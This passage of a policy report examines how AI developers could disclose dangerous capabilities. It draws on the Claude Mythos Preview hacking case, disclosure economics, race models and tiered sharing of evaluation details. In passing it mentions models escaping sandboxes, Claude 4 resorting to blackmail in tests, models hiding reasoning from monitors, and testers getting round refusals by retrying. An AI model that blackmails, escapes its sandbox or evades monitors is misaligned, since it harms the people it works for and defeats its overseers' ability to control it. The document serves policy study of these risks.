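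All of these lags are measured between releases, and trailing developers have unreleased models too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, estimated America's lead over China at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might privately have much better models than anyone in the United States knows about. If so, those models could already be dangerous while outsiders believe the danger is months away.

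### Calculating the warning time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer finds a danger two months before it releases a model, and that the capability lag is five months. If the developer discloses the danger when it finds it, the warning time is 2 + 5 = 7 months, compared with 5 if it waits until release. In general, the warning time is the capability lag plus the time between disclosure and release.

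Defenders then need time to act. Subtracting the time they need from the warning time shows whether the warning came early enough:

| Time defenders need | Disclosure at discovery | Disclosure at release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months to spare | 2 months to spare |
| 6 months | 1 month to spare | 1 month too late |
| 9 months | 2 months too late | 4 months too late |

Early disclosure gives defenders two more months in every row, but it determines whether they finish in time only in the middle row. Even when they cannot finish in time, they can use the extra months to fix the worst weaknesses first.

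Immediate disclosure of a new hacking capability would give six to nine months' warning, which is the two-month head start plus AISI's lag of four to seven months. Risky behaviour can do harm before release, as ROME's did, so the warning for it is shorter by the time the trailing developer's model spends in training and testing. Because harm can occur before release, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that companies test models before employees use them widely. METR adds that responsible disclosure need not be immediate, since secrecy itself gives some protection.

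The time defenders need also varies with the danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that in biology, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders might then be a better use of the warning time.

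### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

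Anthropic limited the model's release to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks, so they had warning before the public did. The launch partners also included Google, which competes with Anthropic in developing frontier models, but not OpenAI.

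OpenAI had little need for the warning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was seeing "similar results" with its own coding model, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI had called Mythos Preview a step up over previous frontier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones", a cyber range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10. That version also completed a second range, which no model had done before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

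Anthropic therefore led OpenAI on this test by weeks at most. This doesn't contradict Pilz and colleagues' model, which barely addresses the gap between two companies with similar budgets. The short lead also fits Anthropic's explanation that the hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer is working on.

Open-weight models took longer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a little over three months after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

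Kimi K3 trailed by more on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The hardest goal is to run any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41.

How much warning the April announcement gave depends on the danger. For attacks on small, weakly defended networks, the public had a little over three months before a model whose weights were soon to be made public completed one in a test, though not reliably. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack. For the most severe browser exploits, the warning period was still running in July.

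Three months was not enough to repair everything. By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It also predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In April, Anthropic had written that defending the world's infrastructure might take years. By the company's own estimates, so, the warning was too short for the whole job, though long enough to protect some of the most widely used software.

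Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos Preview sound formidable, and some people thought it was exaggerating. Epoch AI cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. Axios adds that researchers can find many of the same bugs without such models. But closed American models come with safeguards that CAISI and AISI had to switch off for their tests, so the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence of what an equally capable model would do without those safeguards.

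### What can cut a warning short

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a trailing developer catch up without matching the leader's spending. Buck and Anders think it is probably a substantial part of how open-weight models are trained. If so, the methods of open-weight developers are further behind than their models' scores suggest, and part of their progress depends on continued access to the leaders' models. Leading companies are therefore trying to stop distillation of their models, partly by working together.

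Distillation may also make the lag uneven across capabilities. The Decoder says this may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. A plausible reason is that a rival can copy only what the leading model outputs, and safeguards block much of its help with hacking. If so, restricting access to a model like Mythos Preview could lengthen the warning time for its most dangerous capabilities, even while rivals copy its ordinary skills. But a security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to see where capabilities are heading, and worries that restrictions will leave defenders like him with fewer ways to anticipate what comes next.

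Announcing a dangerous capability might also encourage other developers to pursue it. A company that hears a rival's model can break into well-protected software learns that this is possible, and may spend more on achieving it. Researchers have tried to capture this incentive in formal models of technology races. GPT-5.5 came out only 16 days after the Mythos announcement, so it is very unlikely to have been a response. The announcement may have influenced slower developers, but we can't tell from the test results whether Moonshot would have built Kimi K3 differently without it. Even without an announcement, competitors might soon have found out, since some AI companies are, in Buck and Anders's experience, good at tracking rumours about their rivals.

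The warning can also fail if the trailing developer never tests for the danger. Pilz and colleagues caution that the danger may then become apparent only after the model is widely available. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the government tests. CAISI and AISI published their assessment on 23 July, only four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by retrying a few times. Such developers can at least learn from a leader's warning which tests to run before they publish the weights.

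Leading developers can also miss a capability or find it late. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's ranges was newer than the one AISI tested before the April announcement. AISI concludes that its estimate of frontier AI capabilities can change noticeably with a later version of the same model. A developer that tests once and discloses the result may therefore need to warn people again, even if it has released nothing new.

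## Why developers withhold what they know

Early disclosure gives everyone else more time to prepare, but developers often stay silent or publish only part of what they know. Economists have studied a similar problem among sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Early work suggested that these sellers would soon disclose what they knew.

### When silence counts as bad news

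Suppose every company knows how safe its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can prove it at no cost. Customers assume that a silent company's model is as safe as the average silent company's. If nobody publishes, that average is 0.5, so every company above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the average among the silent falls to 0.25, and companies above 0.25 publish too. This continues until every company except the least safe has published. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

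Unravelling can also hurt the party that discloses. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) includes a small game in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can reveal this publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI reveals it, because an attacker would take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. Silence therefore reveals that a defender is weak. The AI could avoid this only by committing in advance to reveal nothing. A developer may have a similar reason to refuse all questions about a topic such as its security, so that no single refusal reveals anything.

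In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that some companies will withhold bad results if the audience can't tell whether a company has anything to report. Their silence looks the same as that of companies that never ran the test.

To see how many would hide, suppose that safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each company has tested its model with probability *p*. A company that has tested publishes if its result is at least some threshold *t*. The silent companies are then a mixture:

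- Companies that have not tested make up 1 − *p* of the total, and their average safety is 1/2.
- Companies that have tested and are hiding the result make up *pt* of the total, and their average safety is *t*/2.

The average safety of all silent companies is therefore

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* must equal this average. Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

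*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Probability that a company has tested | It hides results below | Share of all companies hiding a result | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When the share of companies that test rises from 50% to 90%, slightly more companies hide their results, although the hidden results are worse on average. The number hiding results falls sharply only when almost every company tests. A law requiring testing would therefore need to cover nearly all developers, and the public would need to know which ones had complied. In theory, the law would not also have to require publication, because everyone would assume the worst of a company that had tested and said nothing. Mandatory testing would also stop companies from avoiding tests to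 have nothing to report.

AI tests fall short of what the theory requires. A company can test a model with poor elicitation and truthfully publish a low score for dangerous capabilities, so the law would also have to specify how hard testers must try. Customers must also understand the result and care about it.

Dye's argument still fits much of what developers do. Outsiders know that OpenAI and Anthropic test for dangerous capabilities, so the companies would look bad if they published nothing. When DeepSeek released V3.2 without documenting any safety tests, outsiders could not tell whether it had run any. Near misses are easier to hide, even for a leading developer, because outsiders don't know when one has happened and a company can't easily prove that it has had none.

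Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly, even when every company has tested. Suppose publishing costs a company *c*. A company at the threshold *t* gets *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by staying silent. It is indifferent between the two, so *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, every company below 0.2 stays silent.

### What disclosure costs a developer

Sharing what they know can harm developers in several ways, and there are three common proposals for reducing that harm. A closed channel limits information to a group that has agreed to keep it confidential. A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use information against a company that reported it in good faith. Anonymity hides which company the information came from.

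| Reason to withhold | Would a closed channel remove it? | Would a safe harbour? | Would anonymity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrets | Only if rivals are excluded | No | No |
| Liability | Partly | Yes, for what it covers | Partly |
| Regulators' attention | Partly | Penalties, but not new rules | Partly |
| Reputation | Mostly, unless someone leaks | No | Partly |
| Antitrust law | No | Yes, if it covers competition law | Partly |
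| Security | Mostly, unless someone leaks | No | No |

A full account of a danger may include commercial secrets, such as the prompts and tools that brought out a capability. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Also in 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues found that self-driving car companies hold back crash data partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A company can share commercial secrets with a government more easily than with its rivals. Sharing them anonymously doesn't protect the company's advantage, because rivals can use the information whoever it came from.

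A leading developer may also withhold discoveries so that it can trade them later. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a trailing competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Liability gives companies a reason to avoid written records. If a model escapes its sandbox during testing and later causes harm, a report on the escape could help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger. A court might order the company to hand over the report even if the company had shared it only through a closed channel. Detailed promises carry a similar risk because they are easier to violate than vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's SB-53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework.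 Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. The same argument applies to an overly broad safe harbour for companies that report dangers, which could protect a company that reported a danger and then did nothing about it.

Disclosure can also lead regulators to investigate a company or delay a release. A safe harbour can rule out a penalty, but it can't stop a legislature from responding with stricter rules. An authority could learn from anonymous reports that a problem was common, but not which model to inspect. Because there are so few leading developers, a description of the model might identify the company anyway.

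A company may not know where its report will end up. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American government institutes that test AI models should pass on to their counterparts abroad. Sharing detailed results of pre-release tests would build trust among the institutes. But doing so without the developer's agreement could damage an institute's relationship with that developer, even after the model's release.

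Publishing worrying test results can damage a company's reputation, as Anthropic found in May 2025. Its system card for Claude 4 described test scenarios in which the model resorted to blackmail or reported its users to the authorities, and many news articles presented this as a fault of Claude. Companies that had not published such tests avoided similar headlines, whether or not their models would have behaved any better. Customers give a company little reason to accept this harm, because they benefit from a reliable model, but the risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone, whichever company they buy from.

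Rival developers who exchange release dates or agree to hold back a model could appear to be colluding under antitrust law, especially if they keep the exchange secret. An independent body could help by removing commercial details before passing information on, but only a legal exemption or clear official guidance would resolve the legal uncertainty.

Of the reasons for withholding information, security most clearly serves the public as well as the company. Detailed test methods could help an attacker bring out the capability being tested, and details of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Sharing only within a closed group reduces both risks, though every additional member could leak. Companies could still disclose more than they do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for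 three kinds of public information about weight security and found that each kind had been published by at least one company.

A closed channel combined with a safe harbour would therefore remove much of the risk of disclosure, but it would not persuade a company to give commercial secrets to its rivals.

### Whether more information makes a race more dangerous

All of these reasons concern the cost of disclosure to the company or its security. A stronger argument against sharing is that it could make everyone less safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, developed it with a mathematical model of a race between teams, which makes the following assumptions:

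1. There are *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*. The larger *µ* is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
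4. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows what two teams would do under three levels of information. The safety formulas are capped at 1, and Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams. The probabilities of disaster come from putting example values into the risk formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

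| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Disaster if *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Disaster if *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 42% | 67% |

When enmity (*e*) is 1, full information is the most dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. If its lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a winner with low capability, which happens only if every team is weak. The last column shows an exception. If enmity is low and capability matters little, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

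In the model, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about one another or themselves. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Today's developers know how their own AI models perform, so the last two rows are more relevant to them. In those rows, sharing raises the risk from 33% to 42% in one example and lowers it in the other.

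The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead give each team a probability of winning that depends on *m*, a measure of how decisive a small lead is. A team ahead by 0.1 wins about 53% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. Learning a rival's capability can calm a race if the teams turn out to be far apart, or intensify it if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the threshold is *m* = 6.

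Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged that belief. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented the rush. It had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed Washington that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

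It is hard to say how decisive a small lead in AI is. Anthropic was only weeks ahead of OpenAI in hacking ability, and in models of such races, close competitors are the most likely to cut corners. But both companies kept selling AI models afterwards, so the lead did not produce a final winner. The losers' AI models can also cause harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk too, both sides took fewer precautions, because each gave up more by being cautious than it gained in safety.

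A developer may also react badly to learning that it is behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is far behind does not consider catching up worth the extra risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. In the paper's theoretical analysis, playing safe regardless of what the opponent does is never the best strategy. When the winner's own risk is high enough, the best strategy is to start safely and then copy the opponent, which requires each player to see how safely the other is playing.

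In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a conclusion that favours openness. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm can respond to the other over time, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which choose only once. The firms can therefore agree to go slowly, each threatening to race if the other breaks the agreement.

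This threat works only if a firm can see what its rival is doing. If a firm can hide its progress for six months, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Both firms race when the danger is low, even if nothing is hidden, but they can hold back when it is high enough, however long progress stays hidden. At intermediate levels of danger, cooperation may depend on how quickly firms can detect each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

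These results show the effects of varying what competitors know about each other's progress, not what they know about danger. In the models, everyone knows from the start how risky the technology is. A warning that a safeguard has failed changes a rival's view of the risk but reveals little about who is ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that such a warning might slow a race between firms. In one of their numerical examples, firms can sustain mutual restraint only if a measure of the danger is at least 0.5, and racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium above 1. If both firms wrongly believed that the danger was 0.4 and a warning convinced them that it was 1.2, they would have reason to slow down. This is an extrapolation, since firms in the model never learn anything new about the danger. By the same reasoning, reassuring news could encourage racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*,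 a study of risky technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, similarly finds that competitors can offset improvements in safety by taking more risks.

Some disclosures reveal both a danger and a developer's progress. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it warned defenders about the model's hacking ability and showed rivals how far the company had got. Concern about the race between developers is therefore a reason to be careful about sharing the results of capability tests, but a much weaker reason to withhold reports of misbehaviour, failed safeguards and near misses.

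### What companies promised and what they did

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies signed the commitments in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

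Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreeing 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. Four of the indicators concern information sharing:

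| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 (12.5%) |
| Has joined or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 (100%) |
| Takes part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 (43.8%) |

All 16 companies met the third indicator by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the government indicator, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Most of the seven companies that met the last indicator did so through the Frontier Model Forum.

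These scores show that companies find it easier to join a forum than to document what they share there. They don't measure how much companies shared privately, because a company that kept its sharing confidential would score zero, and only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. The scores also don't reflect the Forum's information-sharing agreement, which came in March 2025, after the cut-off date.

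Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' promises rather than their conduct. In a rating first published in December 2025 and later revised, they scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, using standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm promise. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

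Scores for sharing information with governments and other companies varied much more. Anthropic and G42 received 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%, while seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety level, and to share worrying biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear capabilities with bodies such as the Forum. Both 90% scores need some caution, because Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and SaferAI, which produced the rating, had helped write G42's framework.

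OpenAI scored only 10% on this criterion, because its framework mentions working with governments and industry without specifying what it would share. Yet it was one of the two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing information with government. Companies can therefore share more or less than they promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document similar to a system card. xAI also weakened its framework during 2025. In February it promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them.

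None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show why such a promise matters. Wang and colleagues recommend that, within about six months of making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done to keep it. If that report also listed the tests a company had run, outsiders could better judge whether the company was hiding something when it didn't publish the results.

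## What can be shared without spreading the danger

A developer that warns others has to choose how much to tell them. In the opening example, the first company could say only that its model had left a sandbox, or it could share the whole test and a record of every command the model ran. The fuller account would help a rival that wants to check its own model more, but it would also be more useful to someone who wants a model that can break into networks.

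### Two harms from sharing

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition can cover a well-kept secret, because the secret might still get out, but it excludes false rumours, even harmful ones.

Bostrom's typology includes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. It also includes attention hazards, where the harm comes from drawing attention to information that may already be public. A company that announces how good its model is at one kind of biological work may create an attention hazard even if it publishes no methods.

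*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an IAPS brief on talks between American and Chinese experts, distinguishes two harms that such talks could cause. Proliferation means spreading information about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities ("dual-use" capabilities can serve both good and harmful ends). Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's or developer's AI already is. The brief focuses mainly on governments but adds that developers may have similar worries about their own secrets.

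Either harm can occur without the other. A company that publishes a better training method may help rivals build stronger models without revealing how strong its own best model is. Announcing that an unreleased model can take over a well-defended network reveals a company's progress, but not how to match it.

People can also disclose a capability without mentioning it. If an employee says that her company has started red-teaming for a particular danger, listeners may infer that its models are close to posing that danger. They may infer the same if the company suddenly tightens its precautions. Guest and Williams are unsure whether such disclosures speed up races, but they see a clearer risk to national security. A rival that learns a country is strong in cyber defence can invest in more sophisticated attacks, and a rival that learns of a weakness can target it.

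A developer can warn others about a new capability without doing much to spread it, but the warning still reveals the developer's progress, as Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did. A leading developer that treats its progress as secret will therefore struggle to give a useful warning.

### From a bare warning to a working tool

We can rank what a developer knows about a danger by how much each piece of information would help someone reproduce it. The safest to share is the fact that the danger exists, followed by how severe it is. The threat model, which describes who could cause harm and by what steps, comes next. It is followed by the test's design, its actual questions or tasks, and the elicitation method used to draw out the capability. The most hazardous to share are artefacts the testers made or found, such as a working exploit, a specially trained model or its training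 data.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published on 18 March 2025, offers companies such a ranking for biology. Tier 1 information can go to the public. Tier 2 information is for trusted networks, which may include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. Tier 3 information is for those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer and, in some cases, a government agency. The Forum recommends sharing information more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard.

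Suppose a new model turns out to be very good at explaining why laboratory experiments with viruses fail. This would help vaccine researchers, but it could also help someone trying to make a weapon. Under the Forum's guidelines, the developer might divide its findings as follows:

| Item | What the public could learn | What the developer would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the danger | The model gives expert-level help with failed experiments | Any specific new biological threat that the tests confirmed |
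| Severity | Overall risk level, and scores next to those of human experts | Detailed analysis of what the scores imply for misuse (Tier 2) |
| Threat model | The general concern and the field of biology | The full scenario (Tier 2, or mostly private for the gravest threats) |
| Test design | Type of test, participants' expertise and known limitations | Full methods (Tier 2) |
| Test items | A sample question with the virus's name removed | The private question set (Tier 3) |
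| Elicitation method | Hours spent, and general principles such as giving the model tools | Further detail (Tier 2, or private) |
| Artefacts | Perhaps that the developer left virology out of the training data | Specialised training data, and ways to exploit a particular model (Tier 3) |

The Forum's tiers differ from the ranking only in restricting private test items more tightly than elicitation methods. This makes sense in biology, where the test questions may themselves contain hazardous knowledge. In hacking, testers can build tasks from published vulnerabilities, so the elicitation method may be more dangerous than the test items.

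Experts consulted by the Forum disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods. Many were in favor, since other researchers need the methods to interpret and reproduce a score. But the same methods could help a malicious user get more out of a model, and the Forum did not find enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. A trailing developer outside the trusted network would therefore learn that a leading model was dangerous but would have to work out for itself how to bring out the same ability in its own model. The Forum doesn't specify how a developer comes to be trusted.

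The ranking is very different if the worry is that a company will unintentionally reveal how capable its models are. The existence and severity of a danger then become the most sensitive information, because they show how far the company has progressed. A test design shows much less, unless only a very capable model could attempt the test. A developer that fears misuse could publish its score without the test, and one that wants to hide its progress could do the reverse.

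How much the Forum would publish also depends on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, since there is less to misuse and reviewers need to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. If developers followed this advice consistently, readers would learn to treat a short report as a sign of a dangerous model, and the public would have the least evidence about the most dangerous models.

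Delays are another difficulty. The Forum suggests that details of a model's vulnerability could go to more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. In hacking, open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by only four to seven months, so a trailing developer could release a model with a similar weakness before learning the details. The Forum allows a vaguer warning to reach the trusted network sooner, if it doesn't reveal the model or the method.

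Working groups that included outside biosafety experts helped inform the tiers, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). But the tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies, which are not concerned only with danger. One reason the companies give for keeping training data private is that it is proprietary.

Companies' choices about what to publish also vary more than the hazards alone would explain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, to compare the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the other two left out. Some of these omissions were probably unnecessary, since a competitor had judged the same kind of detail safe to publish.

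### What rival states could study together

The Forum's Tier 2 depends on its members trusting one another, and rival states mostly don't. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge areas of safety research by four risks. Joint work could advance potentially harmful capabilities worldwide, or improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

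| Area | What it involves | Main risks | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking claims about models, training runs or data centres | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment, and a rival could plant a backdoor | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Writing down agreed procedures and good practice | States may steer standards to their own advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers and software for safety research | A rival could put them to other uses | More challenging |
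| Evaluations | Developing tests and carrying them out | Elicitation methods and scores could help a rival build a capability | More challenging |

Protocols are good candidates for cooperation because they set down what all parties already know. Verification is also suitable because it can be limited to checking a claim without uncovering anything new. For instance, an inspector might confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset without examining what else the model can do. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against backdoors in the verification tools, the partners could develop them in public and pay people to find flaws.

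The ratings vary within an area. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in jointly testing whether models produce false or biased content, but more in jointly testing their hacking ability. They also see less risk in sharing general testing software than in sharing the tests themselves. They don't advise states to avoid the two harder areas.

The paper assesses risks and leaves a comparison of benefits to others. That comparison matters because protocols contain little that the other side doesn't know, which is largely why they are low-risk but also makes them a poor way to warn anyone. If only one developer has found that its model can hide its reasoning from monitors, other developers won't learn this from a protocol based on common knowledge. Rivals could, however, agree in advance on how to pass on such news. Bucknall and colleagues suggest working on a common definition of an AI incident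 and on which facts about an incident to share, and with whom.

Guest and Williams consider it safer to share tests of "evasive" capabilities, which help a model escape human oversight, than tests of offensive ones, such as knowing how to build biological weapons. Testers often have to strengthen a capability to measure it, so explaining an offensive test may teach a rival how to get that capability. Evasive capabilities would be less useful to a rival, because the rival could not control the model either.

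This is a further reason to share reports of misbehaviour more freely than reports of capabilities, though the two overlap. Guest and Williams themselves caution that METR's tests of whether a model can copy itself and keep running might help people build better agents. A developer can reduce this risk by describing the situation in which the model misbehaved, such as a password left where the model could find it, without explaining how to make a model better at exploiting it.

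### The locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why this was possible, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's history of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the United States to explain without revealing sensitive information about its weapons.

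RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact. The lack of such a history hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND therefore recommends that American and Chinese AI safety experts get to know one another now, even if they exchange no technical secrets.

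Pakistan's case also shows how a safety device might increase danger. American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch readiness if it had better control over them. RAND sees a similar problem with AI. A country that can make its models more reliable may use them in more military systems or critical industries, where the remaining failures would do more damage. Safer models could then increase the overall danger, though how likely this is depends on how much safer they become and where the country would have used them anyway.

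The comparison is weakest where AI safety methods also make models more capable. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, makes the model more useful as well as easier to control. RAND points out that a developer could use the technique to promote Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which help developers with fewer chips. The two governments also controlled their own nuclear weapons, whereas much of the knowledge about AI is held by private companies, each with reasons to keep it secret.

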